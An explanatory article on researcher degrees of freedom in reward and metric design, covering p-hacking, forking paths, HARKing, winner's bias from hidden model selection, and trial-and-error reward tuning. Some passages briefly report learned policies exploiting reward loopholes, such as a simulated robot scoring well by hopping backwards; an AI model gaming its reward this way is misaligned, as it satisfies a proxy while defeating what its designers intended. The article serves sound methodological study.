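# Choosing Rewards and Metrics After Seeing the Data: Researcher Degrees of Freedom in AI Alignment Research

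## What does it mean to choose a reward after seeing the data?

Many AI systems learn from rewards, which are numerical scores for what they do. The people who build and study these systems decide which behaviour scores highly, how to judge the finished system, and what to say the goal was. They often make or revise these decisions after seeing people's ratings, earlier training runs or test results. This is usually ordinary engineering, but it becomes a problem for research when people use the same data to make the choice and then to support a claim, because the choice may fit chance patterns in those data that will not recur. Psychologists ran into this problem in the early 2010s, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

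### Reward, metric and objective

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its way of acting (its policy) to increase the total reward over time. The reward function is the rule that assigns these rewards. Suppose a team wants to train a chat model, a program that answers written questions, to be helpful and brief. The model is the policy, each answer is an action, and the team needs a reward function that gives each answer a number.

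Nobody can write helpfulness down as a formula. The usual way round this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which, in the description of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. People read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. The team uses these marks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score $s$. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$:

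$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(a) - s(b))}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for $a$ predicts that about 88% of people will choose it. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to favour answers with high scores. Some teams use another AI system's judgements instead of people's.

Where a program can check the answer, the team can do without a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced this method under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A fixed function checks each answer, which earns a set reward if it passes and zero otherwise. This suits mathematics problems, and also instructions such as a word limit. A program can count words but can't easily check for helpfulness, so the team might combine a learned score with a counted one:

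$$r = s - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{100}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of helpfulness points the reward subtracts for every hundred extra words. The task doesn't determine its value. The natural way to pick one is to train with a few values and look at the results.

The team needs a task metric to judge the finished model, and this metric may differ from the reward function. For example, it could be the share of 500 test questions on which human judges prefer the new model's answer to the old model's. Both the reward function and the metric are proxies for the intended objective, which is the goal the designers say they meant the system to learn. Here, that might be to give people what they need without unnecessary words.

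What a designer wants, the reward they write and the metric they use can differ. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers write it with particular situations in mind, and it may lead to behaviour they dislike in new ones. Metrics can also fail to capture what the designer wants. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote and revised rewards for simulated robots, and two of the researchers watched and rated the results. Of 67 policies learned on a set of humanoid tasks, nine reached more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backwards reached a comparable score on a task meant to involve walking or crawling.

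### The terms from psychology

In any study, researchers make decisions that they could reasonably have made otherwise and that can change the result. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these researcher degrees of freedom. Examples are whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Simmons and colleagues looked at how roughly 30 articles in one journal handled reaction times, and found that researchers used different cutoffs for discarding responses as "too slow", including 1,000, 1,500 and 5,000 milliseconds, and two or three standard deviations from the mean. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can defend whichever one favours the hypothesis. The chat-model team has at least as much freedom, since it can choose the value of $\lambda$, the raters, the length of training and how to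 treat tied verdicts. A specification is one complete set of such choices, including the reward, model, prompt, metric and statistical test.

In the glossary entry *Researcher degrees of freedom*, Lonsdorf notes that the term is technically neutral, although some people use it to mean the opportunistic abuse of flexibility.

P-hacking means using this freedom to try several specifications and report one that gives a favourable result. The name comes from the p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as the observed data if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A researcher who tries several specifications has a more than 5% chance of getting at least one such value by luck. How much more depends on the number of specifications and how similar they are. Simmons and colleagues described the practice as common and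 accepted. They attributed it to real ambiguity about the right decision, combined with the wish for a significant result, and assumed that most researchers strive for honesty.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a researcher can have the same problem after running only one analysis. They compared four procedures. Here $y$ is the data, $\varphi$ is the set of analysis choices, and $T$ is the resulting test.

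| Procedure | Notation | What the chat-model team would do |
|---|---|---|
| One test, nothing to choose | $T(y)$ | Compare the two models on all 500 questions, the only analysis the design permits |
| One test, chosen in advance | $T(y;\varphi)$ | Record before training that it will leave out tied verdicts, and then leave them out |
| Forking paths | $T(y;\varphi(y))$ | Read the answers, notice that many questions need only one line, and run a single comparison on the rest |
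| Fishing | $T(y;\varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$ | Run the comparison on ten groups of questions and report the best |

Fishing is an older name for p-hacking. On a forking path, the team runs only one test and reports it truthfully. The p-value is still wrong, because its calculation assumes that the team would have run the same test on any other data, when in fact the team would have picked different questions if it had seen different answers.

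Gelman and Loken's best-known case is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that students could guess the future position of erotic pictures, but not other pictures, more often than chance. Bem told critics that he had settled on this hypothesis beforehand, and Gelman and Loken accept his word. But success with the other pictures, success in only one sex, or a score below chance on the erotic pictures could also have passed as evidence for extrasensory perception. They call this "a one-to-many mapping from scientific to statistical hypotheses". They also came to regret the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking", partly because people who know they ran only one test conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them.

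Usage of "p-hacking" varies. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, apply the term to self-serving choices of data and analysis that researchers make during the analysis instead of in advance. That definition includes some cases with only one test.

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known, as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it all along. *The Costs of HARKing* likens it to a sharpshooter who fires at a barn, paints targets around the holes and then claims to be a good shot. A researcher can do this after a single conventional test. The numbers stay the same, but they no longer show that a prediction survived a test it could have failed. The psychologist Mark Rubin distinguishes between constructing a new hypothesis after seeing the results, retrieving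 one from the published literature, and suppressing one that the researcher did hold. He considers construction never acceptable and retrieval always acceptable. He accepts suppression only when the study tested the hypothesis poorly and the hypothesis has no bearing on the study's conclusions.

It is dishonest to knowingly hide nineteen failed tests or misstate when a hypothesis was formed. But forking paths require no dishonesty, and the other practices often involve little. A researcher who has worked with a result for months may sincerely believe she expected it.

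### Three choices that can come late

In the chat-model project, the team can choose the reward, the metric or the objective after seeing data. Each of these choices involves different data and weakens a different claim.

The reward is the choice that teams most obviously revisit. A team may notice in the preference labels that raters nearly always picked the longer answer, and add the length penalty for that reason. It may watch the learning curves, which plot reward and performance during training, and raise $\lambda$ when the answers start getting longer. Or it may train three models, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and keep the one that does best on the test questions. These choices weaken any claim that this reward, or the method behind it, works better than another, because training runs vary by chance and a lucky run at 0.2 looks the same as a good choice of $\lambda$. The team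 can still claim that the finished model is good, provided that someone tests it on new questions. RLVR leaves much of this freedom in place, since the team still decides what the checker accepts and how much a pass counts relative to the rest of the reward.

Changing the metric late weakens both the claim that the model has improved and the estimate of how much. The data here are the model's answers to test questions and the judges' verdicts on them. Suppose the judges prefer the new model on exactly half of the 500 questions, so there is no gain, but its answers are a third shorter. The team could report wins per hundred words, count ties as wins, or drop helpfulness as the headline and announce a model that is just as good in fewer words. Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, list 34 degrees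 of freedom, including close counterparts of these moves: selecting one of several measures of the same thing, trying different ways to score it, and promoting another quantity to the main outcome, which medical researchers call outcome switching. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest that HARKing in machine learning can extend to the choice of performance metric and data set. The late metric may well be better, since wins per hundred words is arguably a fairer measure of a model that ought to be brief. But the team chose it after seeing these 500 answers, so they are poor evidence that the model does well on it.

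Researchers can change the intended objective after training by rewriting one sentence. Here the data are the trained model's behaviour, and the claim is about whether the system learned what its designers intended. If the chat model turns out curt, answering in one line and omitting warnings that a user would want, the team can write that it aimed for directness and got it. It can also write that it aimed for considerate answers and that the model learned the wrong goal. The same transcripts then support a success or a failure, depending on an aim that nobody recorded before training. This is HARKing applied to the objective instead of the hypothesis, and if the paper drops the word "helpful" without saying so, it is also suppression in Rubin's sense.

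Outsiders have little to check such a statement against. The reward code can't show whether it is true if Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are right that a reward is only partial evidence of what its designer wanted. Even people who share an aim can disagree about whether a system met it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so in the way they expected. The room for disagreement depends on the task, though. For the humanoid robots, 70 of 73 ratings gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness.

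### Searching for a good reward

A team still doesn't have to fix its reward on the first day. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a good theoretical reason to search for one, using an analogy with evolution. An animal's fitness is its reproductive success, but it learns from rewards such as the taste of food or novelty. Evolution built in these rewards because they led to fitness. The designer of an artificial agent can likewise separate the fitness function, which scores the agent's whole history, from the reward function, which the agent learns from.

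Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They trained agents with 3,240 different reward functions and compared the fitness each one reached. Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one included a penalty for thirst, although the fitness function does not include thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size. Some rewards made quenched thirst so attractive that the agent kept itself from getting thirsty but gained little fitness.

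Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, restate the definition of the best reward with a task metric $M$ in the place of fitness:

$$r^{*}_{D} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r,D}}\big[M(\tau)\big]$$

$D$ stands for the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment (or a range of these). Training with reward $r$ under $D$ yields the policy $\pi_{r,D}$. $\tau$ is one stretch of that policy's behaviour, and $M(\tau)$ is its score on the task metric. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such stretches, and $\arg\max$ selects the best reward, meaning the one whose trained agent has the highest average score, whether or not that reward resembles the metric. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives the original version as an equation, which averages fitness over a range of environments.

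*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the function the designer uses to evaluate the agent from the function that guides the agent. Conventional reinforcement learning uses one function for both. If the metric itself is among the candidate guides, the best candidate can do no worse than the metric, and it does better only when the agent has limits, such as an inability to plan far ahead. Real agents always have limits. A metric that gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else is often too sparse to learn from, as Booth and colleagues point out, so practitioners add rewards for steps along the way.

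Under the formula, the chat-model team can therefore train with many values of $\lambda$ and look at the results. But it has to keep the metric $M$ fixed while the reward $r$ varies, because a team that adjusts $M$ to suit the policies it has obtained no longer has a fixed standard for "best". The formula doesn't include the intended objective, so the search can't show whether $M$ captures it.

The formula contains a true average, but the team can only estimate it from 500 questions and perhaps one training run for each $\lambda$. Suppose the judges prefer the model trained at 0.2 on 56% of the questions, the highest of the three figures. Choosing 0.2 is sensible for building a product, where a slightly lucky choice does little harm. A paper reporting that a penalty of 0.2 lifts preference to 56% is harder to justify, because the team picked 0.2 for its 56%, and the figure on new questions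 will probably be lower. If the team then tunes the raters' instructions against the same 500 questions, it is engaging in adaptive reuse, which means using earlier results on a data set to decide what to try next on it.

The team could get a less biased figure from a held-out test, an evaluation not used for any choice during development. Before seeing any data, it could have filed a preregistration, a public, dated record of its hypotheses, measures and planned analyses. Or it could publish a multiverse analysis, which reports results for all reasonable specifications, not only the winning one. The team could still ship the model with $\lambda$ at 0.2 after doing any of these.

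## How much can a later choice inflate a result?

The chat-model team chose a length penalty of 0.2 because judges preferred that model on 56% of the test questions, and the figure will probably be lower on new questions. The size of the drop depends on how many alternatives the team could choose from, how similar they were and how noisy the test is. The same three factors determine the false positive rate, which is how often a team will announce an improvement when there is none. This rate is easier to calculate than the drop.

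### False positives from several tests

Suppose the team tries $k$ changes, none of which makes any difference, and tests each one at the 0.05 level. Each test then has a 95% chance of coming out non-significant, as it should. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them do so is $0.95^k$, and the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This is about 10% for two tests, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

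In practice, the alternatives a researcher can choose from are rarely independent. Two metrics computed from the same answers tend to rise and fall together, so trying the second adds less chance of a false positive than an independent test would. Simmons and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. They generated random data for two groups of 20 with no true difference, ran several analyses on each data set, and counted how often at least one gave p < 0.05. They repeated this 15,000 times for each of the following situations.

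| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| A. Test two outcome measures that correlate at 0.5, and their average | 9.5% |
| B. Add 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C. Control for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D. Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
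| All four | 60.7% |

Situation A is the closest match to a team with two candidate metrics. Its three tests would give a false-positive rate of 14% if they were independent. Because they overlap, the rate is 9.5%, still nearly double the nominal 5%. The other situations correspond to the team collecting more verdicts, adjusting for the length of the question, or dropping one value of $\lambda$ from the comparison. Even at a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, the researcher who uses all four freedoms gets a false positive 21.5% of the time.

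Situation B allows only one extra look at the data. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after every additional one, up to 50, finds a significant effect 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues also produced a false result with real people. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their dates of birth, than students who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The researchers had left out a third song, checked the results after about every ten participants, and collected about a dozen measures, one of which, the father's age, they chose as a control. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

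*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated a wider range of cases, with three, five or ten outcome measures and correlations of 0, 0.3 or 0.8 between them. Ten uncorrelated measures gave a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, as the formula predicts. Stronger correlations lowered the rate, but larger samples did not, because a test at the 0.05 level has the same 5% error rate with 30 participants per group as with 300. The total rate depends on the number of tests and how much they overlap. Because of this overlap, each further freedom tends to add less. In one simulated regression study, trying several rules for removing outliers would have added 10 percentage points by itself, but added only 3.5 after the researcher had tried other things on the same data.

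The number of possible analyses can grow quickly because choices multiply. In *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) studied oxygen levels during brain surgery and counted five open decisions, four with two options and one with three, which makes 48 specifications. They also describe a paper that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. The researchers had tested many other foods as well. Critics shuffled the babies' sexes at random, repeated the tests, and concluded that at least one p-value this small would turn up by chance about 28% of the time, the rate expected from nearly a hundred independent tests.

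The rate drops sharply if the same choice has to produce a significant result twice. With twenty independent metrics, the chance that at least one is significant in a single experiment is 64%, but the chance that at least one is significant in both of two separate experiments is $1 - (1 - 0.05^2)^{20}$, or about 5%. *Accumulating evidence across studies* extends the simulations of Simmons and colleagues to sets of studies that must use the same methods, and finds that this consistency protects against p-hacked findings.

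### One test with the error rate of two

The same arithmetic applies on a forking path, where the team runs only one test. Suppose half of the 500 questions need only one line, the other half need a longer answer, and the new model is no better than the old one on either half. The team reads the answers, notices that the new model is doing well on the one-line questions, and tests whether judges prefer it there. If it had done well on the longer questions, the team would have tested those instead, and could have justified that choice equally well by saying that a brief model that can still handle hard questions is worth reporting.

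The team runs one test in either case. But it always runs the test on the half that looks better, so the result is significant whenever the better half is. Writing $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the new model's lead on each half, in standard errors, and using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level (which requires a lead of 1.645), the false-positive rate is

$$P\big(\max(z_1, z_2) > 1.645\big) = 1 - 0.95^2 \approx 9.8\%$$

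This is the rate for two tests. If the team always ended up with the most favourable of ten groups of questions, the rate would be 40%. Choosing between two metrics, such as plain preference and wins per hundred words, also raises the rate, even when the team uses all 500 questions. If the two metrics correlate at 0.5 and the team tests whichever looks better, the rate is about 9%.

These figures apply when the choice follows the results perfectly. In practice it may follow them only loosely, and the true rate then lies between 5% and the figure for several tests. If a colleague who had not seen any answers or verdicts picked the one-line questions, the rate would stay at 5%, because the choice could not depend on which half had done better by chance.

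Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who uses p-values has to take into account tests that a team would have run on different data, even if nobody ran them, though they concede that this is somewhat paradoxical. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, made the same point in response to a statement by the American Statistical Association, which had asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they conducted. He agreed with the request but thought that disclosure was not enough. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, describes analyses as additional tests if other samples would have prompted them.

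If researchers try several reasonable metrics and keep the only one that shows an effect, the p-value from those data is not valid, even if that metric is the least noisy. Gelman and Loken discuss an argument for keeping it, taken from a paper by Humphreys and colleagues, which is that the metric that shows an effect may well be the least noisy. That can be a good reason to use it in the next study.

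### The best of several equal variants

An error rate says nothing about the size of the exaggeration. To find that, suppose the team trains $k$ models with different rewards, all equally good, and reports the highest score. The score of variant $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,F + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the true quality that all the variants share, and $\sigma$ is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one score. $F$ is luck common to all the variants, for instance because the test questions happened to suit them, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck specific to variant $i$. Both $F$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of any two variants.

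The variants differ only in $\varepsilon_i$, so the one with the highest score is simply the one with the highest $\varepsilon_i$. The shared luck $F$ can help or hurt, but it averages out to zero. On average, the winning score is therefore too high by

$$\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\, m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent standard normal variables. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the version with independent errors and notes that winning and having the largest error are then the same event. Decision analysts call the effect the optimizer's curse. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the original illustration, in which the best of three equal alternatives looks better than it is by 0.85 standard errors on average.

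For a test of 500 questions on which the judges split evenly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 500}$, or about 2.2 percentage points. If we round this to 2 points and assume the scores correlate at 0.5, then with five variants $m_5$ is 1.16 and the average excess is $2 \times 0.71 \times 1.16$, or about 1.6 points. With 27 variants it is about 2.8 points.

| Variants tried | $m_k$ | Average excess of the best score |
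|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.8 points |

The inflation grows slowly as more alternatives are tried, and the first few account for much of it. If the three values of $\lambda$ were equally good, the best result, like the team's 56%, would be about 1.2 points too high on average.

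Larger tests make false claims smaller but no less common. With 2,000 questions instead of 500, the standard error from the choice of questions halves, and so does the excess. To reduce the effect of luck in a particular training run, the team would need to train each variant several times, because more questions don't help with that.

Real variants are rarely exactly equal, and when they differ, "too high" can mean different things. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three comparisons: with the true value of the best option, with a fixed control, and with the true value of the selected option. The average exaggeration is the same in all three when the variants are equal and the control, such as the old chat model, was not selected for its score.

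In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured how much picking the best result inflates real scores. They ran one language model in eight set-ups, varying the randomness of its output, the examples in the prompt and whether it reasoned step by step. They scored every set-up on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and treated those scores as the true accuracies. Then they repeatedly drew 64 of the questions and picked the set-up that did best on them. On average, its score was 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best set-up and about 3.5 points above its own, because the set-up they picked was 0.4 points worse than the best one. A statistical model with normally distributed errors and the same correlations predicted 3.05 points for the first gap, which they measured at 3.09,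 although such models tend to overstate the gap when each score rests on only a few questions.

They also tried splitting the 64 questions so that each set-up was tested on a different eight. The excess rose to 18.9 points, partly because scores on only eight questions are very noisy, and partly because the set-ups no longer faced the same easy or hard questions. Testing every variant on the same questions is an easy way to limit the bias.

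### Why similar variants inflate less

Readers of a result often don't know how many variants the developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) model a developer who privately scores $k$ related variants and publishes only the best, next to a fixed competitor. They ask whether that variant's lead shows that any of the developer's variants is truly better than the competitor.

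The calculation starts from the case in which every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. Among all the cases where the claim is false, this is the one where a large lead is most likely, since a worse variant would have less chance of producing it. Yang and Chen scale the scores so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Any two variants correlate at $\rho_w$ (within the family), and each variant correlates with the competitor at $\rho_b$ (between families). The chance that the best variant leads by more than $x$ is then

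$$P(L > x) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x - G}{\sqrt{1-\rho_w}}\right)^{k}\,\right]$$

$L$ is the published lead, and $G$ is the luck that affects all the leads equally. $G$ combines the family's luck with the competitor's, and its variance is $1 + \rho_w - 2\rho_b$. $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For a fixed $G$, the remaining luck is independent across variants, so the $k$-th power is the probability that all $k$ leads stay below $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this probability over the possible values of $G$, and 1 minus the average is the probability that at least one lead exceeds $x$.

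Selecting the best variant inflates the result only through luck that differs between variants. The size of that luck is $\sqrt{1-\rho_w}$, the same factor as in the formula for the average excess. The factor shrinks to zero as $\rho_w$ approaches 1. At that limit, all 27 variants get the same score, so choosing the best one doesn't raise the result.

With one variant, a lead has to exceed 1.645 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. With 27 independent tries, the threshold is about 2.9. Yang and Chen calculated what 27 correlated variants require when $\rho_b$ is 0.5:

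| Correlation between variants | Lead required, in standard errors | Independent tries with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

So 27 variants can count as anywhere from 5 to 19 independent tries. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, so does the lead in this case. A single model would need to lead by 3.3 points, while the best of 27 would need to lead by 5.4 points at a correlation of 0.56 and by 4.6 points at 0.86.

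A reader usually knows neither $k$ nor $\rho_w$, so Yang and Chen plot a sensitivity curve for a given published lead. For each value the reader might assume as the lowest correlation between variants, the curve gives the largest number of hidden variants at which the lead would still be significant. If the curve has a height of 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead is still significant with up to 17 hidden variants, provided that every pair correlates at least that strongly. It would not be significant with 27. The curve can't show how many variants the developer tried. It also has to use the lowest correlation between any two variants rather than the average. A family of near-copies with one odd member has a high average correlation, but the odd member still gives the developer a real second chance at a high score. When Yang and Chen audited a public leaderboard, most leads were too small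 to pass even the test for a single variant.

The choice of correlation matters a great deal. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small language model and scored them on two tests: MMLU, with 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics problems. Pooled over all the questions, the variants' results correlated at 0.90, mostly because they agreed on MMLU. But the ranking used the plain average of the two test scores, and GSM8K's score is much noisier because the test is shorter. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the average, though it had less than 9% of the questions. The variants' results correlated at only 0.40 on GSM8K, and the average scores used for the ranking correlated at 0.46.

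With 27 variants and a standard error of 2 points, the formula gives an average excess of 1.3 points if the correlation is 0.90 and 2.9 points if it is 0.46. An auditor who used the pooled correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.46 would miss more than half of the excess.

The correlation of 0.46 assumes that new data would be new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen let the MMLU subjects vary as well, the correlation rose to 0.92, because the variants were strong and weak in the same subjects. Ten variants trained by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to preference labels without a separate reward model, correlated at 0.81 on the ranked score, while most of the other families Yang and Chen trained were between 0.42 and 0.58. Variants of a reward may therefore be more closely correlated than other kinds of variants, but one family of ten variants is weak evidence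 for that.

All of this assumes the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores. The guarantee no longer applies if the developer used each score to design the next variant, a practice called adaptive reuse.

### Chance, real improvement and the wrong measure

So far the variants have been equally good, so the winner's lead was pure luck. Usually some rewards are better than others, and a search tends to find them. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the alternatives move further apart. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that true differences between models can only reduce the selection bias, since a clearly better model tends to win without much luck.

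Arbuzov gives a formula for the case in between. It uses the reliability of the scores, $R$, which is the share of their variation that reflects true quality. If $\sigma_e$ is the size of the error that the variants don't share, the winner's score is too high by

$$\sigma_e\,\sqrt{1-R}\;\, m_k$$

In the example with five variants, $\sigma_e$ is $2 \times 0.71$, or 1.4 points. If the variants are equal, $R$ is 0 and the formula gives the 1.6 points found earlier. If their true quality also varies by 1.4 points, $R$ is 0.5 and the winner will score about 2.3 points above the average variant. Half of this lead is real, so the search was worthwhile, but the other half is luck, so the reported score is still 1.2 points too high.

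The team can't tell from the winning score alone how much of it is luck, but only a real improvement will persist on new questions and across repeated training runs. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. On 64 shared images, the best score exceeded the best true accuracy by 0.8 points. The winner's lead was mostly luck, but not entirely, because the classifiers' true accuracies differed by up to 1.1 points.

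A metric that measures the wrong thing causes a different error, which new questions from the same source won't reveal. Suppose the judges tend to prefer answers with bullet points, whether or not they help, and one of the rewards produces more of them. That variant may gain 3 points on the first 500 questions, and it will gain about 3 points on the next 500 as well. The formulas above wouldn't reduce this gain, because they correct only for luck.

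Adding evaluators reduces bias only to the extent that their biases differ. Arbuzov calculates what happens with twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, as they might after the same training. Averaging their scores cuts the random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. The average therefore looks far more precise but is almost as biased as a single evaluator's score. A bias that raises every variant's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that favours particular variants can, and a search over many rewards includes more variants that it might favour.

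## What happens when people tune rewards by trial and error?

A lead that comes from lucky questions shrinks on new ones. But a reward can also fit something that stays the same across tests, such as the training algorithm used when the team chose it. If the chat-model team chooses $\lambda = 0.2$ with one algorithm, the 56% result could persist on thousands of new questions and still disappear when another team uses the same penalty with a different algorithm. Booth and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this problem in 2023.

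### How people design rewards

Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes the usual procedure as a loop. The designer writes a candidate reward, picks an algorithm to test it with and trains a policy. If the behaviour isn't right, the designer changes the reward and trains again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions that researchers sometimes call this "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

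Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers who train self-driving cars how they had designed their rewards. In all eight publications for which they got an account, the researchers had adjusted the reward by hand until the car drove acceptably. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 had used trial and error on their most recent one. Both samples are small, and "trial and error" could mean anything from one bug fix to fifty rounds of tuning. Thirteen of the 24 had changed the reward because performance had stopped improving, and seven because the agent was exploiting a loophole. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written, so a reward tuned for one algorithm can easily be reused with another.

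### A reward made of four numbers

Booth and colleagues used a modified version of Hungry Thirsty, the food-and-water grid from *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. As in the original, the task metric counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry, and a thirsty agent can't eat. An episode lasts 200 steps. Eating prevents hunger for only one step, and after drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. A good agent therefore eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and returns to the food.

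The reward on each step depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it completely:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | $a$ | $b$ |
| Not hungry | $c$ | $d$ |

Booth and colleagues write this as $[a, b, c, d]$. Using the metric as the reward gives $[0, 0, 1, 1]$. A designer who wants the agent to learn faster might raise $b$, so that the agent gets some reward for drinking before it has found the food. Adding extra rewards like this is called shaping.

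A learning context is an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let $D$ be the full range of contexts that matter, and $D_1$ the one or more contexts in which the designer tested the reward. Reward $r_1$ is overfit to $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)]$$

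$r_1$ is overfit if it gives better results than $r_2$ where the designer tested it but worse results over the whole range. Suppose $r_1$ scores 60 with algorithm A and 20 with algorithm B, while $r_2$ scores 50 with both. If A and B matter equally, $r_1$ is overfit to A, because it averages 40 and $r_2$ averages 50. A company that will only use A should still choose $r_1$. So whether a reward is overfit depends on what someone wants to claim for it.

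### Do different algorithms agree on the best reward?

Booth and colleagues first measured how much the ranking of rewards changes with context. They built rewards from nine values between −1 and 1, dropped those that obviously encode the wrong task, and trained agents with the remaining 5,196. The agents used Q-learning, a simple method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

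The researchers varied two of the learning algorithm's settings, or hyperparameters. The learning rate controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates. The discount factor controls how much value a reward loses with every step of delay. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, at 0.8 it keeps 11%, and at 0.5 almost nothing. They did ten training runs for each reward at each setting. Each reward's score was the average number of steps without hunger over all of training, out of a possible 400,000, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour.

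They then took 107 rewards that people had written and trained agents on them with Q-learning and three neural-network methods. DDQN, like Q-learning, estimates the value of actions, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. These runs were longer, and agents could score up to one million.

Booth and colleagues compared pairs of rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of reward pairs ranked in the same order in both contexts minus the share ranked in opposite orders, with an adjustment for ties. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

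| Contexts compared | Rewards | Tau | Pairs in the same order, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
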